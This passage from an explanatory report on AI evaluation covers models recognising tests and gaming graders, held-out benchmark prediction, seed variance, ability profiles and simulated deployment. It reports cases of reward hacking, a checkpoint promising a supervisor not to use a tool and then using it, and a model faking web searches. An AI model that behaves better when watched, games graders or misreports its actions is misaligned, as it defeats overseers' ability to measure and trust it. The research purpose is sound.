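Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that another group had trained to exploit its tests. Swapping the grader's preferences changed how often the original model used a certain coding style by 33 percentage points towards what the grader preferred, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

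### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can often infer from a prompt that it is probably being tested, and then act differently from how it would in normal use. An option-pricing model such as Heston's behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking its fit to market quotes.

Højmark and colleagues report that when a prompt openly set the grader's preferred coding style against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and followed the user. An evaluator who looked only at the code would conclude that the model served users, when it may have followed the user to pass the test. Partly for this reason, they taught preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

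In tests designed to get models to consider a grader, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30–32% of runs, and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Written reasoning can miss some awareness of grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model and its safety tests. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation was affecting what it did.

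These figures concern graders, mostly during training, and don't measure how often models recognise safety tests. A model can also know that a grader will score its work without behaving any worse.

The more tests a model recognises, the more its measured cheating rate can understate its rate outside tests. Suppose a model never cheats in tests it recognises, but would cheat in them as often as in the others if it didn't recognise them. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its cheating rate outside tests is its measured rate divided by 1 − r. A model with a measured rate of 0.8% would cheat 1.1% of the time outside tests if it recognised 30% of them, and 8% of the time if it recognised 90%. A model with a measured rate of 4.1% that recognised 30% would cheat 5.9% of the time outside them. So if Astra recognised 90% of Gray Swan's scenarios and Fable only 30%, Fable would be the more honest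 of the two in ordinary use. There is no evidence of this, but cheating rates alone can't rule it out.

Recognising a test can also make conduct look worse. In one run of the promise-breaking task, the late o3 checkpoint reasoned that the grader would test its code and fail the model if the code didn't pass. It then promised the supervisor not to use the editing tool, and used it anyway.

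## Which evaluation methods reduce what benchmark scores leave open?

When evaluators can't test an AI model directly on a new kind of task, they can measure the typical error of predictions from other tests, check how much models with equal scores differ, or describe the new task in terms of abilities that older tests have measured. These methods narrow the range of likely results but don't guarantee any particular one.

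### Holding out whole test types

An evaluator can estimate how well existing tests predict a new type of test by holding out each existing type in turn. They fit a predictor on the other types, predict the results on the held-out type and record the error. Many researchers hold out randomly chosen questions instead, which makes the predictor look much better at predicting new types than it is.

Suppose a model takes four tests of 100 questions each. A simple predictor uses the average score on questions of the same type if any such scores are available, and otherwise the average over the other types.

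| Test | Actual score | Prediction after seeing half of each test | Prediction after seeing only the other three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 90% | about 90% | 50% |
| Grammar | 80% | about 80% | 53% |
| Algebra | 40% | about 40% | 67% |
| Geometry | 30% | about 30% | 70% |

If the evaluator holds out a random half of the questions, the errors come only from chance and are typically 6 to 10 points. If the evaluator holds out a whole test, the errors are 27 to 40 points. Adding questions would shrink only the chance errors.

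Researchers often score such predictors by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, the AUROC is about 0.79 for random questions and 0.21 for whole tests. The score for whole tests is below 0.5 because removing an easy test lowers the average of the rest, so the easiest tests get the lowest predictions.

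Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared three real predictors in this way for 15 language models on 20 benchmarks. The first used ratings of the abilities each question demands. The second was a Llama model fine-tuned to read the question and predict success. The third used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

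| Predictor | Random questions held out | Whole tasks held out | Whole benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

An evaluator who held out only random questions would have judged the first two predictors equally good. The last predictor did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, perhaps for the same reason as in the example.

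Benchmark results usually hold for new questions of the same type. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared models using small subsets of a benchmark and found the comparisons almost as reliable for new questions from that benchmark. By contrast, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained models on nine standard tests and ran them on a tenth, and scores on the tenth often dropped sharply.

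Even 20 benchmarks are a small sample of test types. If the next benchmark were drawn from the same population as those 20, its error would have a 1 in 21 chance of being larger than any seen so far. The chance could be much higher if the new test is designed to be unlike the old ones, as people often do and as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a separate type, because leaving out one algebra benchmark while keeping another is not much better than leaving out random questions.

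A single average error can also hide differences between models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted new models' scores from five known scores, the median error was 3.3 points for GPT-4.1 but 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Measuring the spread among equally scored models

Developers could turn the ResNet-50 and BERT experiments into a routine check. They would retrain a model with several random seeds, run a stress test on the versions with matching scores on the standard test, and report how much their stress-test scores vary.

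*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* applied the method to gender stereotypes as well as to accuracy. Its BERT models rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. For a range of occupations, the researchers checked whether the models rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

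A report that gives a range of scores should also give the number of versions tested, because the range tends to widen as more are tested. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 1.1 standard deviations for two versions, 2.3 for five and 4.5 for fifty.

Ten training runs cost about ten times as much as one, so repeating training is impractical for a frontier model. Even at 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated only its most important configuration, with three seeds. Across those seeds, the average score ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, but the effect of the method under study on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 extra models, the largest with only 410 million parameters.

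Small models may exaggerate the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, but the smallest models did not. However, they compared the models' next-word predictions, and models that agree on those could still differ on a stress test.

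Evaluators can instead repeat only the last stage of training, which takes less compute. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data with five seeds each, then gave them 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Every version complied substantially more than the original model did, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect but not its size.

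A single run can also give the wrong sign for an effect. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs with the same objective gave estimated effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reported a positive or a negative effect, depending on the run.

Repeating only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, doesn't capture differences that arise earlier. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in the random seed for pretraining, the long first stage. Among models with nearly the same pretraining loss (the average error in their predictions), success at generalising after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. The researchers then fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. The good and bad models performed consistently,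 and only borderline ones varied much. A developer who fine-tuned one pretrained model many times could therefore get similar results each time and wrongly conclude that the whole training method is reliable.

Saved checkpoints, compressed copies and rival companies' models with equal scores are also easy to compare. But they differ not only by chance, so the spread in their results on new tests doesn't isolate what the standard score leaves undetermined.

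Adding test questions can't replace training more models, because it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the uncertainty from the choice of questions at 3.4 points and the variation between training runs at about twice that. If the two are independent, the total is about √(3.4² + 6.8²), or 7.6 points, and even unlimited questions would reduce it only to about 6.8. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) nevertheless relies mostly on single models, because extra test episodes cost far less than retraining.

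When the claim is about a training method, the number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares methods by treating each run as one observation and checking how often a random regrouping of the runs would give as large a difference. With three runs per method there are 20 possible groupings, two of which are the most extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. *Shallow Beliefs* uses four or five runs per method, which lowers the minimum to 0.008. Many researchers have far fewer runs. In a review of 85 language-processing papers cited in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), 24 used a single fixed seed.

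### Predicting from an ability profile

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method can't predict scores on a test that no model has taken. Zhou and colleagues' method can, because it needs only the questions. It has four steps:

1. Write a rubric for each of 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. Each rubric runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more.
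2. Have a language model rate every question in a large battery on all 18. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions.
3. Run the AI model on the battery. Its ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level.
4. Rate the questions in the new test, and predict success with a statistical model trained on the AI model's results from step 3.

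In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The question requires level 4 on the second scale, where the model reaches only level 2, and its strength on the third scale doesn't help.

The predictions for new benchmarks have an average AUROC of 0.75, which makes them useful but far from certain. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on random questions to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's leading models are more like o1 than GPT-4o, so o1's lower figure is the better guide to how well the method would predict their results on new benchmarks.

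*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method of that name predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This probably overstates the result. The ADeLe Team lists an AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. If the 88% is the first of these figures, it is an AUROC rather than an accuracy, and it applies only to new questions from familiar tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the battery correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

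The ADeLe Team argue that defining abilities in advance is better than extracting them by factor analysis. If every current model has an ability, or every one lacks it, it can't explain differences between their scores, so factor analysis won't find it. Defining abilities in advance avoids this problem, but the method, like Dupire's, needs an assumption of its own, which is that success depends only on the listed demands. The rubrics leave out navigation, for example, and the battery contains few tasks that require an agent to act and adapt, so a good record on written questions is weak evidence of how a model will do on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

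Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended the method to cover conduct. They gave each question a lower and an upper limit on tendencies such as caution, and assumed that a model is likely to succeed only if its tendency lies between them. Adding these ratings raised the AUROC on whole held-out benchmarks by 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models. The gain is small, and it is in predicting correct answers rather than cheating or deception. The measured tendencies also followed the system prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more in most cases, so a conduct profile measured under one prompt may not apply under another.

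### Testing closer to real use

Testing a model on whole jobs avoids having to guess how errors combine over many steps. *UpBench* (2025) uses real freelance jobs, and experts write 5 to 20 marking criteria for each, including mistakes to avoid.

Developers increasingly use automated audits to test models' conduct. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates any tool responses and holds a long conversation with the model under test. An audit can try far more situations than a person could write by hand. But *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditor models may refuse to play malicious users or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. One way to measure what auditors miss is to plant hidden behaviours in a model and check whether the auditor finds them, as *AuditBench* (2026) does.

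An invented scenario may also look unrealistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) checks this by recreating real tasks as audits and having a model judge which transcript looks more realistic. Keeping the task the same helps distinguish an unrealistic environment from an unrealistic request.

The best evidence on whether tests before release predict behaviour afterwards comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The same automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four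 releases.

Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, it predicted the direction of these changes 92% of the time. The existing tests, which use prompts that have caused problems before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. So a model's behaviour on deliberately difficult prompts was a poor predictor of how its behaviour in ordinary use would change.

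Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast of no change would probably also have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, where it was more accurate on 8.

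The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. The rerun gave different rates, which showed that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

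The simulation also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original code, past tool responses and other records.

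Simulations are still likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Monitoring after release can catch these failures only after they happen. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system, so monitoring has to continue.

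Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Looking inside the model

Someone who could see the coin in the coin-toss market would know whether the share was going to move, even though vanilla prices don't reveal it. Nobody can look inside a real market this way, but a developer can read all of an AI model's weights and internal activity. The developer can therefore, in principle, use those internals to distinguish two models that behave identically on every test. Anthropic's monitor did something similar when it detected signs that a model was aware of a grader the model never mentioned.

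Sceptics can reply that internal differences between models needn't change how they behave. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how copies of a small language model learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. Copies trained with different seeds improved in much the same way, but the parts responsible were in different layers. An alarm tuned to one copy's internals might therefore fail on another.

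Working out what an internal signal means is harder. Researchers usually compare the signal with behaviour in cases where they know the truth, such as when they have told the model to lie. They must then assume that the signal means the same thing in new situations, which again extrapolates from one type of test to another. Suppressing the signal and seeing the behaviour change is better evidence, but only for the situations tried. Internals are most useful for deciding where to test next and for raising doubts about a model that has passed every behavioural test.

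### What banks can check and AI evaluators can't

Testing under conditions closer to real use resembles calibrating to one-touch options, since both add evidence from cases more like the ones that matter. Comparing models with equal scores resembles the calculation behind a bank's capital deduction. But a bank can express the spread between models in euros and hold that amount in reserve. A developer who finds that equally scored models cheat at rates from 1% to 20% can't convert that range into a reserve, and can only restrict what the model may do or test it further.

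A bank can also compare its model with a dealer's quote for a one-touch option before it trades. There is no such quote for the rate at which an AI model will deceive its users in a new job. The closest equivalent is the rate measured after release, which is available only after the decision to release and depends on a grader. A grader that can't recognise some kind of deception will miss it both in the simulation and in real use, so the forecast will look accurate.
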